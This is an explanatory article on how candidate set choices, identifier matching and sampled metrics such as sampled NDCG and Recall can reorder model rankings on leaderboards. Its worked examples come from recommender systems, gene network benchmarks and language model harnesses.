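# How identifier mapping and candidate set choices change model rankings

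## How a leaderboard turns model outputs into ranks

A leaderboard is a table that orders models by their scores on a shared test, or benchmark. Researchers cite leaderboards to show that a new method beats older ones, and buyers and regulators consult them when they choose or assess a system. Each score depends on a protocol, which is the full set of choices the evaluator made in turning the model's raw output into that score.

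Two of those choices rarely appear beside the results. The candidate set is the list of items a model must score or rank in one test case, which may include the correct one. Identifier mapping is the matching of names or codes in one source to those in another, such as the film titles a model writes and the entries in a catalogue. An evaluator who changes either one can change every score in the table without changing the models. The ranking often stays the same, but sometimes a different model comes first.

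### One test case from output to rank

Suppose an evaluator is testing how well models predict what users watch on a film service with 10,000 titles. The evaluator takes one user's viewing history, hides one film, *Amélie*, and gives the model the rest. A good model should put *Amélie* near the top of its suggestions.

Suppose a language model answers with a list of film titles. One line reads "Le Fabuleux Destin d'Amélie Poulain", but the catalogue entry reads "Amélie (2001)". A program that requires identical strings finds no match and gives the model no credit for a correct answer. A looser program finds the match but may also accept different films with similar titles. The evaluator has to pick a rule, and the choice can change the score substantially. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that exact matching recovered only 49.6% of the items that a human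 annotator had confirmed, even after the program standardised the characters. A conventional recommender outputs catalogue numbers and skips this step, so a strict rule can greatly lower a language model's score without affecting the conventional recommender's.

Next the evaluator chooses the negatives, the films that count as wrong answers and are ranked against *Amélie*. Some of them are films that the user would have loved but never came across. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev, 2021) describes three sets of candidates that researchers rank: every available item, only the items that occur in the test data, or the correct items mixed with a random sample of others. The recommender then scores each candidate, and the evaluator sorts them by score to get *Amélie*'s rank, say third.

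A metric turns that rank into a score, but the metric's name in the column heading may not identify exactly what the evaluator computed. Tamm and colleagues fed the same predictions from one model to ten software libraries. Precision and recall matched across libraries, but mean average precision took five different values between 0.003 and 0.073, some of them the result of bugs. Seven of the 15 papers they examined did not clearly define their metrics. Because the experiment used only one model, it is evidence that scores differ between libraries, but not that model rankings do.

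Finally, the evaluator averages each model's scores over all test cases and sorts the models by their averages. Someone has to decide which cases to include and how much weight to give them. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between chatbot answers, differ substantially between prompt categories, so the mix of prompts affects the overall order. Cases can also drop out unnoticed, and the missing cases may differ from model to model.

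Readers can rarely reconstruct all this afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) gathered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric from public reports on AI systems. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the evaluation, such as the limit on answer length or the amount of randomness in the model's sampling. The paper's list of basic settings did not include candidate sets.

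### Recommenders, genes and language models

Most research on recommender systems uses old records, hiding some of what users did and checking whether the model ranks it highly. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, surveyed 517 papers, which yielded 1,497 paper–dataset pairings. In about 36% of the pairings, researchers hid a single interaction per user. They picked it at random in 21.2% of all pairings and took the latest one in 14.5%. A random pick allows the model to train on events that came after the one it must predict. The survey treats the choice of negatives as a separate decision, and advises readers to take a score as a property of a "model–protocol combination".

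In genomics, many answers are correct at once. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off, and a gene regulatory network maps which factor controls which gene. Methods infer this network from measurements of gene activity in single cells by scoring each pair of a factor and a possible target. The evaluator then compares the scores with a reference network of known relationships. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (Kendiukhov, 2026) lists four choices that papers in this field rarely report or control: the pairs to score, the reference network, the mapping of gene names and the tissue. In a related task, a model predicts how the activity of all other genes shifts when an experimenter silences one. According to *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues,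 2026), some papers on this task measure error on the 20 genes that changed most, some on the 1,000 most active genes, and some on all of them. One of the metrics in that study excludes every case in which a model predicts no significant change, so two models' averages can cover different cases.

A multiple-choice benchmark for language models supplies the questions, the options and the answer key. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) points out that it leaves open the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, and whether the evaluator reads the answer from the model's text or from the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The harness, which is the software and settings that present the test and read the answer, fixes all three, and papers often don't report which way of reading they used. The harness also determines whether the model sees the candidate answers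 together. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a cloze format, where the model scores each answer text without seeing the others, from a format where the prompt lists all the options and the model chooses a letter.

### What the metrics reward

For a single correct item at rank r among n candidates, Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, give these definitions:

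- AUC = (n − r) / (n − 1)
- Recall@k = 1 if r ≤ k, otherwise 0
- reciprocal rank = 1 / r
- NDCG = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

When there is only one correct item, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of wrong candidates ranked below it. Recall@k measures only whether the item is in the top k. Average precision, the mean of the precision at each rank that holds a correct item, equals the reciprocal rank. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) falls more gently than reciprocal rank as the item moves down the list, and evaluators often set it to zero below rank k.

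With *Amélie* at rank 3 of 10,000, AUC is 0.9998, Recall@10 is 1, reciprocal rank is 0.33 and NDCG is 0.50. At rank 30, AUC drops only to 0.997, while Recall@10 falls to 0, reciprocal rank to 0.03 and NDCG to 0.20. All of these metrics except AUC are top-heavy, meaning they give more weight to the top of the list. Krichene and Rendle note that moving an item from position 101 to 100 raises AUC as much as moving it from 2 to 1. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) favors top-heavy metrics for recommendation on the grounds that users look only at the first few items.

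The choice of metric alone can decide which model ranks first. Suppose one model ranks the correct films for two users at 3 and 5,000, and another ranks both at 100. The second model has the higher mean AUC (0.99 versus 0.75), but the first has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.17 versus 0.01).

Tasks with many positives need other measures. The evaluator sets a threshold and counts every gene pair that scores above it as a predicted link. Precision is the share of predicted links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the method found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The evaluator can also vary the threshold from strict to lenient and plot precision against recall. The area under this curve (AUPR) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number.

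An AUPR is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of candidates that are positive. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the base rate, which *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* puts at 0.5 for a balanced set and 0.09 for a set with ten negatives to each positive. An AUPR of 0.3 is therefore worse than guessing on the first set but well above it on the second. Evaluators also start the curve in slightly different ways. Precision is undefined when a method predicts no links, and according to *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, only some evaluators add an artificial starting point.

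### Comparing two rankings

This example uses three invented recommenders, Ash, Birch and Cedar, and two test users. The candidates are films of the same genre as the hidden film under the first protocol, and the whole catalogue under the second. Each recommender's score is its mean reciprocal rank.

| Model | Ranks, same genre | Score | Ranks, full catalogue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1, 2 | 0.750 | 2, 4 | 0.375 |
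| Birch | 1, 1 | 1.000 | 5, 10 | 0.150 |
| Cedar | 4, 5 | 0.225 | 10, 20 | 0.075 |

A margin is one model's score minus another's under the same protocol. Ash's margin over Birch is −0.250 with same-genre candidates and +0.225 with the full catalogue. The sign changes, so the pair is a reversal. Kendiukhov's test for a reversal is that the product of the two margins is negative. Cedar trails both other models under either protocol, so only one of the three pairs reverses and the reversal rate is 33%.

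Kendall's tau expresses the same thing on a scale from 1 (every pair in the same order) to −1 (every pair reversed). It is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the reversal rate, so a tau of 0 means that half the pairs have reversed, about what shuffling the names would produce.

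The champion set contains the models that rank first under at least one defensible protocol, in this case Ash and Birch. The term comes from Parupudi, who uses it for models that rank first under at least one of the harness settings tested. The protocols must be defensible because almost any model could win under a sufficiently unreasonable one. Membership in the set doesn't show how narrowly a model won, so Parupudi reports the margin for every first place.

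Real tests have produced both low and high values of tau. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian language models, alike except for their training text, under two setups and got a tau of −0.6, meaning that 12 of the 15 pairs were reversed. The model trained on a web corpus named MADLAD-400 came first under one setup and last under the other. The setups differ in five choices, from the question format to the averaging, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the reversals. Nor does one striking example show how often setups disagree. *AuditRepairBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing AI agents, varied its own thresholds, weights and averaging rules in twelve ways, within a range it described as sensible. Tau stayed above 0.92 and the winner never changed.

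### Why every score can fall and the order stay

All three invented models score lower when the candidate set is the full catalogue, but their order changes because they lose different shares of their scores. Ash loses exactly half. Birch loses 85%, because it ranks many films from other genres above the right one, and the first protocol had excluded those films. If all three models had lost half, Birch would still lead Ash by 0.500 to 0.375.

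Kendiukhov writes the margin between two methods as b × g, where b is the base rate and g is the gap between their scores after dividing by the base rate. If a new candidate set changes b but not g, the margin shrinks or grows but keeps its sign, so the two methods stay in the same order.

The catch is in the "if". Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that a change in base rate can swap two classifiers even when neither one has become any better or worse at telling positives from negatives. With recall and the false positive rate (the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly accepts) held fixed, precision still depends on the base rate η:

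precision = recall × η / (recall × η + false positive rate × (1 − η))

Suppose classifier A finds 90% of positives and wrongly accepts 10% of negatives, while classifier B finds 60% and wrongly accepts 1%. When half the candidates are positive, A has the higher F1, 0.90 to 0.75. When one in a hundred is positive, A's false positives far outnumber its true positives, and B has the higher F1, 0.46 to 0.15. In Kendiukhov's terms, g has changed sign, although the evaluator changed only the mix of candidates. The formula describes the score change correctly, but a change in g does not prove that the methods' underlying ability to separate positives from negatives has changed.

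Averaging scores across users can also change the order of models. Discounted cumulative gain adds up the credit for all of a user's hidden items, and its normalised form divides that sum by the best total possible for that user. The order stays the same if every user has the same number of hidden items, because the divisor is then constant. When the numbers vary, normalising gives less weight to users with many hidden items, so a model that did well for them can drop in the ranking. On one public dataset, *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) found that normalising reversed the order of roughly 25% of randomly chosen pairs of models.

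An unequal change in two models' scores reverses their order only if it favors the model that was behind and exceeds the original margin. Ash and Birch change order because the shift between them is 0.475 and the original margin was 0.250. The largest shift in the table, 0.700, is between Birch and Cedar, but their order stays the same because Birch started 0.775 ahead.

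## Scoring against a random sample of wrong answers

Ash and Birch swapped places when the evaluator expanded the candidate set from films of one genre to the whole catalogue. In many recommender papers, researchers shorten the candidate set by drawing wrong items at random for each test case, often about 100, and ranking the correct item against them. A metric computed this way is called a sampled metric. Full ranking uses every item in the catalogue.

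Scoring against a random sample of wrong answers takes less computation than scoring against all of them, but it biases Recall, average precision and NDCG. The bias differs from model to model, so it can change which model ranks first. Sampled AUC is slightly noisy but correct on average.

### Why researchers sample

The time full ranking takes depends on the number of test cases and the size of the catalogue, as *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) notes. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho, 2021) traces the shortcut of using a random sample of wrong answers, or negatives, to a 2008 paper by Yehuda Koren, who drew 1,000. The figure of 100 came from a later paper that tested recommenders on films and Pinterest images, and others copied it regardless of catalogue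 size. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) lists papers that used 100 negatives for catalogues of 4,000 to 2 million items.

The time language models take to score candidates is a new reason to sample wrong answers. *REPREC* (Kavuru, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender in which a language model answers a yes-or-no question about one candidate at a time. The evaluation ranks the correct product against 200 wrong answers, half of them drawn in proportion to popularity. On a set of Amazon toys and games, inference took 173 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. If the time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, ranking all 11,924 products would take about a week.

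It is hard to say how common the practice is today, because none of the sources here gives the share of studies that used it in 2025 or 2026. Kavuru and colleagues call it standard, and Hidasi and Czapp called it a common and severe flaw in 2023. Mancino and colleagues list biased sampling of negatives among the known weaknesses of offline evaluation, but their survey stops at papers from 2024. Still, these sources show that researchers continue to publish sampled results six years after *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2020), the full version of Krichene and Rendle's paper, advised against them.

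### The rank inside a random sample

Suppose a model places the correct item at rank r in a catalogue of n items. Then r − 1 of the n − 1 wrong items score above it. If the evaluator draws one negative uniformly, the chance that it outranks the correct item is

p = (r − 1) / (n − 1)

Now the evaluator draws m negatives, each independently of the others. The number that land above the correct item follows a binomial distribution with m draws and probability p, so

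sampled rank = 1 + Binomial(m, p)

Krichene and Rendle build their whole argument on this line. (If the evaluator never draws the same item twice, the distribution is hypergeometric rather than binomial, but its mean is the same.)

If a model ranks *Amélie* 100th of 10,000 films and the test samples 99 negatives, each negative has a probability p = 99/9,999, or about 0.0099, of ranking above *Amélie*. On average, 0.98 negatives do. The chance that none do is (1 − p)⁹⁹, or 37%. In those draws *Amélie* ranks first, although hardly any user would scroll far enough to see it in the full ranking.

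Sampling does not change the expected AUC. In the sample, AUC is 1 − (sampled rank − 1)/m. The expected value of (sampled rank − 1)/m is p, so expected AUC is 1 − p, or (n − r)/(n − 1), which is the AUC under full ranking. The two match because AUC is a linear function of rank, so its average depends only on the average rank.

The other metrics are nonlinear in rank, and sampling makes them closer to linear. Exact Recall@10 drops from 1 to 0 between ranks 10 and 11. Its expected sampled value declines gradually because it is the probability that at most nine sampled negatives rank above the correct item. With 99 negatives and 10,000 items, this probability is almost 1 at rank 212, 0.80 at rank 743, and 0.05 at rank 1,548.

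For average precision, Rendle derives a closed formula that holds whenever r is greater than 1:

expected sampled average precision = (1 − (1 − p)^(m+1)) / ((m + 1) × p)

Under full ranking, an item at rank 2 has a reciprocal rank of 0.5 and an item at rank 100 has 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1. With 99 sampled negatives, the same two items average 0.995 and 0.637, so most of the advantage of ranking near the top disappears. The same happens with NDCG.

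The extreme case is a single negative. The sampled rank is then either 1 or 2, and for any metric M the expected score is

M(2) + (1 − p) × (M(1) − M(2))

Since 1 − p is the exact AUC, every metric that gives more credit for first place than for second ranks models in the same order as AUC when there is only one sampled negative. Recall@k with k of 2 or more gives every model a perfect score, so it cannot rank them. A table with both NDCG and average precision would show the AUC ordering twice. With 100 negatives, the metrics fall between this extreme and their exact forms, and how close they are to each depends on the size of the catalogue.

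### Three recommenders and two winners

Krichene and Rendle illustrate the problem with three invented recommenders, five test cases and 10,000 items. These are the ranks each recommender gives to the correct items:

- A: 100, 100, 100, 100, 100
- B: 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482
- C: 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548

They scored each list under full ranking, then repeated a sampled evaluation with 99 negatives 1,000 times and averaged the results.

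| Metric | A, full | B, full | C, full | A, sampled | B, sampled | C, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.990 | 0.555 | 0.843 | 0.990 | 0.555 | 0.843 |
| Average precision | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.101 | 0.630 | 0.336 | 0.325 |
| NDCG | 0.150 | 0.122 | 0.208 | 0.724 | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| Recall@10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.567 |

Under full ranking, C wins on all three top-heavy metrics because it is the only recommender that puts a correct item in the top ten. Its average precision is ten times that of the others. In the sample, A wins on every metric. C comes last on average precision because its one excellent result, at rank 2, scores hardly more than each of A's mediocre ones, and its three worst results lower its average. A and B have the same average precision under full ranking, but A scores almost twice as much as B in the sample.

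One reply is that the sampled scores are valid but misleadingly labeled. In *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) describe a result that some of them published in 2020: sampled Recall@k approximately equals full Recall at a much deeper cutoff, f(k), where f is nearly linear. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System*, a 2024 dissertation, plots both Recall curves for several algorithms on data from the review site Yelp and finds that they follow the same trend.

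In the example, with 99 negatives and 10,000 items, sampled Recall@10 should correspond to full Recall at a cutoff of roughly 1,000. Full Recall@1000 is 1.0 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, very close to the sampled values of 1.000, 0.400 and 0.567. A sampled score therefore carries information about the full ranking. But a service that shows ten films has little use for a measure of the top thousand, and a reader who sees a column headed "Recall@10" will not guess that it holds such a measure. This correspondence also applies only to Recall.

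### More negatives and more repetitions

Drawing more negatives brings the sampled metric closer to the exact one, but the order of the models can change several times on the way. Rendle's formula gives these expected values of average precision for the three recommenders:

| Negatives | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.907 | 0.428 | 0.543 | A, C, B |
| 99 | 0.637 | 0.341 | 0.326 | A, B, C |
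| 200 | 0.434 | 0.282 | 0.266 | A, B, C |
| 500 | 0.200 | 0.178 | 0.223 | C, A, B |
| Full ranking | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.101 | C, then A and B level |

(The values for 99 negatives differ slightly from the 1,000-run averages above because those averages still contain some chance.) An evaluator who checked the order by doubling the sample from 99 to 200 would find no change and might reasonably conclude that it was stable. Rendle finds that Recall@10 needs even more negatives, about 5,000 (half the catalogue), before the order is reliable.

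Repeating the draw doesn't correct the ranking either. Scores from a single run with five test cases vary widely. Averaging over many runs removes this variation, but the averages approach the expected values, 0.637 for A and 0.326 for C, which still put the models in the wrong order. A larger test set has the same effect, so A's lead over C can be highly statistically significant.

Krichene and Rendle also saw this with real recommenders. On film ratings from MovieLens, their uncorrected sampled metrics had a low standard deviation across runs, but they consistently ranked the worst recommender on the top-heavy metrics as the best.

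### Four neural recommenders on public data

The three invented lists are an extreme case, and Krichene and Rendle's experiment used one dataset. Dallmann and colleagues tested whether the problem affects published comparisons. They trained four neural networks that predict a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones. GRU and NARM read the sequence step by step, and SASRec and BERT4Rec use the transformer design found in language models. On five public datasets, the researchers hid each user's last item and measured Recall@10 by full ranking, against 100 uniform negatives, and against 100 negatives drawn in proportion to popularity. The binomial formula above does not cover popularity sampling, which changes the chance that a negative outranks the correct item and so changes what the score measures.

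The order of the models changed on all five datasets, including Amazon Beauty. ML-1m and ML-20m are MovieLens collections of about 1 million and 20 million ratings, and Steam is a video game store. For the four datasets other than Amazon Beauty, the winning models and Kendall's tau with the full ranking are listed below.

| Dataset | Winner, full | Winner, uniform | Tau, uniform | Winner, popularity | Tau, popularity |
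|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Games | NARM | BERT4Rec | 0.67 | BERT4Rec | 0.67 |
| ML-1m | GRU | SASRec | 0.33 | BERT4Rec | −0.67 |
| ML-20m | BERT4Rec | SASRec | 0.00 | BERT4Rec | 0.67 |
| Steam | BERT4Rec | BERT4Rec | 0.67 | BERT4Rec | 0.00 |

On ML-1m, BERT4Rec came first with popularity sampling (0.663 against GRU's 0.628) and last under full ranking (0.160 against 0.224). Of the six pairs of models, only GRU and NARM kept their order, and their sampled scores were the same to three decimal places.

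The paper that introduced BERT4Rec used popularity sampling. Dallmann and colleagues reproduced its order of GRU, SASRec and BERT4Rec, from worst to best, when they used the same sampler. Under full ranking, BERT4Rec no longer won on every dataset, a difference that the sampled evaluation had hidden. It still won on the two largest, ML-20m and Steam, and Dallmann and colleagues suggest that it benefits from more training data.

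They also could not find a sample size that was reliable on every dataset. On Amazon Games, nearly every size gave the same order. On Steam, the order was almost stable with uniform sampling, but with popularity sampling it kept changing between 500 and 2,500 negatives. The datasets' basic statistics, such as size and density, did not explain which ones would be stable.

Tau is coarse with only four models, since each reversed pair lowers it by 0.33. The authors repeated the random draws 20 times and got the same scores to three decimals, so the ranking changes aren't due to chance in the sampling. Chance in training could still matter, and retraining could easily swap models as close as GRU and NARM on Steam (0.198 and 0.196 under full ranking). BERT4Rec's fall from first to last on ML-1m is too large to dismiss as chance in training.

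### Correcting the sampled rank

An evaluator who has to sample can at least undo the shrinkage. Sampled rank minus 1, divided by m, is an unbiased estimate of p. Solving for r gives Krichene and Rendle's corrected rank:

corrected rank = 1 + (n − 1) × (sampled rank − 1) / m

With 10,000 items and 99 negatives, each place in the sampled ranking corresponds to 101 places in the full catalogue. A sampled rank of 1 stays at 1, 2 becomes 102, and 3 becomes 203. The evaluator then applies the metric to the corrected rank.

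The correction increases variance. An item at true rank 100 has a 37% chance of getting a corrected rank of 1, and so an average precision of 1. Otherwise, its average precision is less than 0.01. The standard deviation for a single test case rises from 0.29 to 0.48. Krichene and Rendle therefore advise running corrected evaluations with several different samples, and warn that real differences between models may become harder to detect.

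The correction is also incomplete, because the corrected rank is right on average but a top-heavy metric computed from it is not. For A, B and C, the correction gives an expected average precision of 0.378, 0.273 and 0.224. All three are closer to the true values, but C is still last. The simple correction did better in Krichene and Rendle's MovieLens experiment, where it identified the true order of pairs more often than the uncorrected metric did.

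Their more elaborate method drops the idea of estimating the rank. It looks for a table of m + 1 scores, one for each possible sampled rank, that minimizes

the sum over all true ranks r of (expected score at r − M(r))² + γ × (variance of the score at r)

The squared term is the bias at each true rank, and the constant γ sets how much bias the evaluator accepts for less variance. Least squares gives the best table exactly. This table gave better results than the simple correction in the paper's experiment, but the evaluator has to choose γ carefully.

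Li and colleagues object that γ does not depend on the number of test users. Averaging over more users reduces the variance of the final score but not its bias, so a method used on a large test set should accept more variance in exchange for less bias. Their version divides the variance term by the number of users, which removes γ. It also estimates how common each true rank is instead of assuming that all are equally common. They compared the methods by their average error in Recall@K for K from 1 to 50, with 100 candidates per user. For one linear recommender on Yelp data, their version reduced the error from 18.6% to 4.8%. For another model, on Pinterest data, both methods had an error of 2.75%.

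A correction formula cannot recover ranking information that the sample lacks. When the correct item comes first among 100 candidates from a catalogue of 10,000, it is probably in about the top 1% of the catalogue, but the evaluator cannot tell whether it ranks 2nd or 50th. Li and colleagues call this the "blind spot", and it is why C stays last after the correction.

They propose drawing larger samples for users where the correct item's rank is more uncertain. The evaluator starts with a small sample for each user. If the correct item ranks first, the evaluator doubles the number of candidates and ranks again, repeating this until a negative ranks above the correct item or the sample reaches a ceiling (3,200 in their experiments). A statistical model then estimates the distribution of true ranks from the results, accounting for the different sample sizes.

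On the Pinterest data, adaptive sampling needed about 260 to 310 candidates per user on average, and its errors in NDCG were between 1.4% and 1.8%. Fixed samples of 500 had errors between 2.6% and 4.3%. For one nearest-neighbour recommender on Yelp, adaptive sampling brought no improvement. Li and colleagues also counted how often each method picked the true winner among five recommenders on Pinterest. On NDCG@10, adaptive sampling succeeded in 84 of 100 repetitions and fixed samples in 58 to 60. On average precision, adaptive sampling succeeded in 68 and fixed samples in 52 to 57. Adaptive sampling is clearly better than the usual fixed samples, but it still picked the wrong winner by average precision about one time in three.

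### Whether full ranking is the right standard

In *On Target Item Sampling in Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, Cañamares and Castells (2020) dispute the assumption we have made so far, that full ranking gives the true order of models. They too found that shorter candidate sets can reverse the order. On MovieLens, the model that came first under full ranking was fifth of eight when the candidates were only the films each user had rated. They ask which of the two orders to believe.

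People mostly choose what they listen to, so ordinary ratings contain little information about the songs they skip. To avoid this bias, Cañamares and Castells used the Yahoo! R3 dataset, which contains ordinary ratings of 1,000 songs by 5,400 users, plus a survey in which each user rated ten songs picked at random. They ranked eight recommenders using the random ratings and took that order as their reference. They then ranked the same recommenders using the ordinary ratings, with candidate sets made up of each user's rated test songs and a varying number of unrated ones.

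Agreement with the reference peaked between the two extremes, at about 100 unrated songs for precision and recall in the top ten and about 20 for NDCG.

They attribute the peak to ties. When the candidate set is very large, liked songs are so rare in it that many users have none in any model's top ten, and the models tie at zero. When it is very small, every model's top ten must contain nearly the same songs, and the models tie again. Ties don't show which model is better, so an evaluation with fewer ties gives more information about how the models compare. On Yahoo! R3, ties were fewest near the candidate set size where agreement with the random ratings was highest. On MovieLens, ties were fewest with about 50 unrated films for NDCG and 200 for precision and recall, but MovieLens has no random ratings to confirm that those sizes rank the models better.

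This is the best argument for sampling, because it gives a reason why a smaller candidate set could be more accurate, not just faster to compute. It does little to justify the standard practice, though. 100 unrated items are a tenth of a catalogue of 1,000 songs but only a hundredth of a percent of a catalogue of a million, where the problem that Krichene and Rendle describe is far worse. The evidence also comes from one dataset and eight recommenders, and Cañamares and Castells acknowledge that the two peaks may have lined up so closely partly by chance. In their experiments, small candidate sets also left some nearest-neighbour recommenders unable to score enough items to fill a list of ten.

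Full ranking also has a weakness, because it counts every film the user hasn't seen as a wrong answer. If a recommender ranks ten films the user would love but has never heard of above *Amélie*, it gets no credit for them, and *Amélie* falls to eleventh place. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (Tian, 2020) reports a simulation in which preferences were missing from the records, and the evaluation sometimes ranked a recommender that just suggests popular items above a perfect personalized one.

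Sampling reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If a user would love 50 unseen films out of 10,000, full ranking compares the correct answer with all 50, while a random sample of 99 negatives includes at least one of them less than half the time. Experiments are needed to determine whether this reduction outweighs the distortion that sampling introduces.

*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) ranked 97 model configurations on ordinary MovieLens ratings, using full ranking, 1,000 uniform negatives and 1,000 popularity-weighted negatives. It compared each order with one based on much fuller feedback from 51 users, who had judged a pool of films recommended by several algorithms. When the aim was to recommend ten films that users were very interested in, even the best agreement was weak. Under matching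 settings, tau was 0.29 for popularity-weighted negatives, 0.26 for full ranking and 0.23 for uniform negatives, with heavily overlapping margins of error. For a list of 100, full ranking agreed best, with a tau of 0.43, followed by uniform negatives at 0.36 and popularity-weighted negatives at 0.18.

So full ranking beat uniform sampling on most of their MovieLens measures, this time against a reference that did not assume full ranking was correct. But a tau of 0.43 means that more than a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order.

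Their other dataset, KuaiRec, comes from a short-video service that showed 1,411 users nearly all of 3,327 videos. Every design gave a negative tau, which means the ordinary evaluation tended to reverse the model order obtained from the fuller feedback. The researchers suspect several causes, including the use of watch time in place of ratings and a random split that ignored the order of events. For videos that users had watched twice over, the settings that agreed best gave a tau of −0.24 for full ranking, −0.21 for uniform negatives and −0.19 for popularity-weighted negatives. The evaluation had gone wrong for other reasons, and changing the candidate set made almost no difference.

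## Choosing which wrong answers a model must beat

Uniform sampling gives every item in the catalogue the same chance of becoming a wrong answer, and most of the items drawn are easy to reject. A user who watches French romantic comedies is unlikely to pick a random war documentary next, so even a crude model ranks *Amélie* above it. Many evaluators therefore use a sampler that favors harder wrong answers, such as popular films or films the user has seen before. Harder wrong answers lower the scores and can also change which ranking of the items scores highest.

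### How the sampler changes the best possible ranking

Yu and Ha (2026), in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, prove this for systems that predict a user's next interaction, such as the next page a Wikipedia editor will change. Let p(v) be the true probability that the user's next item is v, and q(v) the probability that the sampler draws v as a negative. The evaluator takes one correct item from p, draws K negatives independently from q, and shuffles them. The chance of getting a particular set of candidates with v_j as the correct one is proportional to

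p(v_j) × (the product of q over the other candidates)

This equals p(v_j) / q(v_j) times the product of q over all the candidates. That product is the same whichever candidate is correct, so it cancels:

probability that v_j is correct = [p(v_j) / q(v_j)] / [the sum of p / q over all candidates]

A model therefore gets the best expected reciprocal rank by sorting on p/q, although a user would want it to sort on p.

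Suppose a user will watch film A next with probability 0.3 and film B with probability 0.1. The sampler draws A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1, and the test uses one negative. The test pairs the two films when A is correct and B is the negative (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03) or when B is correct and A is the negative (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). B is therefore correct in 0.05 of every 0.08 such cases, or 62.5%, because its ratio of watch probability to sampling probability is higher (1.0, against 0.6 for A). A model that ranks the films by their true watch probabilities scores lower on these cases than one that puts B first.

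With a uniform sampler, q is the same for every item, so dividing by it doesn't change the order of the items and the ideal ranking stays ideal. Real models are imperfect, however, and Krichene and Rendle showed that a small uniform sample can still reorder them. A popularity sampler also favors models that lower the scores of popular items, which may be one reason Dallmann and colleagues got different winners with it.

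The extreme case is a sampler that draws only items the user has interacted with before. If the correct item is new to the user, it is the only unfamiliar candidate, and a model can find it without any information about the user's taste. Yu and Ha measured this with a model whose only input is whether the user has interacted with the item before. Its best weight for familiarity is the log-odds that a correct item is familiar minus the log-odds that a negative is. On listening records from LastFM, about 82% of correct items and 12% of negatives sampled uniformly were familiar, which gives a weight of +3.5. When every negative was familiar, the weight fitted on the same records was −8.6, so the model ranked unfamiliar items above familiar ones.

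### Six models on four datasets

Yu and Ha then trained six models on records from LastFM, Reddit, Wikipedia and an online course (MOOC). CRAFT compares each candidate with the user's history, and CRAFT-R adds a module that uses how often the user has chosen that candidate before. DyGFormer looks for overlap between the history of the user and the history of the candidate. The researchers ranked the full catalogue once for each test case and calculated the expected score for 20 uniform negatives from that rank, so luck in the draw plays no part. These are the mean reciprocal ranks of the models that changed places:

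| Dataset | Model | 20 negatives | Full catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | CRAFT | 0.4283 | 0.0636 |
| LastFM | DyGFormer | 0.4161 | 0.0811 |
| MOOC | CRAFT | 0.7627 | 0.4625 |
| MOOC | CRAFT-R | 0.7593 | 0.4568 |
| MOOC | DyGFormer | 0.7565 | 0.4686 |
| Wikipedia | CRAFT | 0.8948 | 0.7366 |
| Wikipedia | CRAFT-R | 0.8985 | 0.7101 |

On MOOC, DyGFormer moves from third place to first, but most pairs of models keep their order. The six models form 15 pairs on each of the four datasets, and only four of these 60 comparisons reverse: two on MOOC, one each on LastFM and Wikipedia, and none on Reddit.

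Some of the reversals are also between models with nearly equal scores. CRAFT leads DyGFormer by 0.012 on LastFM with 20 negatives, but CRAFT's score had a standard deviation of 0.011 across only three training runs, so it is hard to say that CRAFT was really ahead.

On Wikipedia, the number of negatives affects whether CRAFT-R's extra module seems worth adding. With 20 negatives, the module's gain is +0.0037, with a 95% interval that includes zero. On the full catalogue, it is −0.0266, with an interval from −0.0526 to −0.0005. Increasing the sample to 100 negatives would not have revealed this loss, because the measured gain rises to +0.0106.

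Whether the module helped or hurt predictions on Wikipedia depended on the training objective. When Yu and Ha retrained both models with CRAFT's original objective, the module improved predictions under both protocols, with gains of +0.0345 and +0.0629. The same change turned a small loss on MOOC into a gain. The candidate set still changed the size of the effect.

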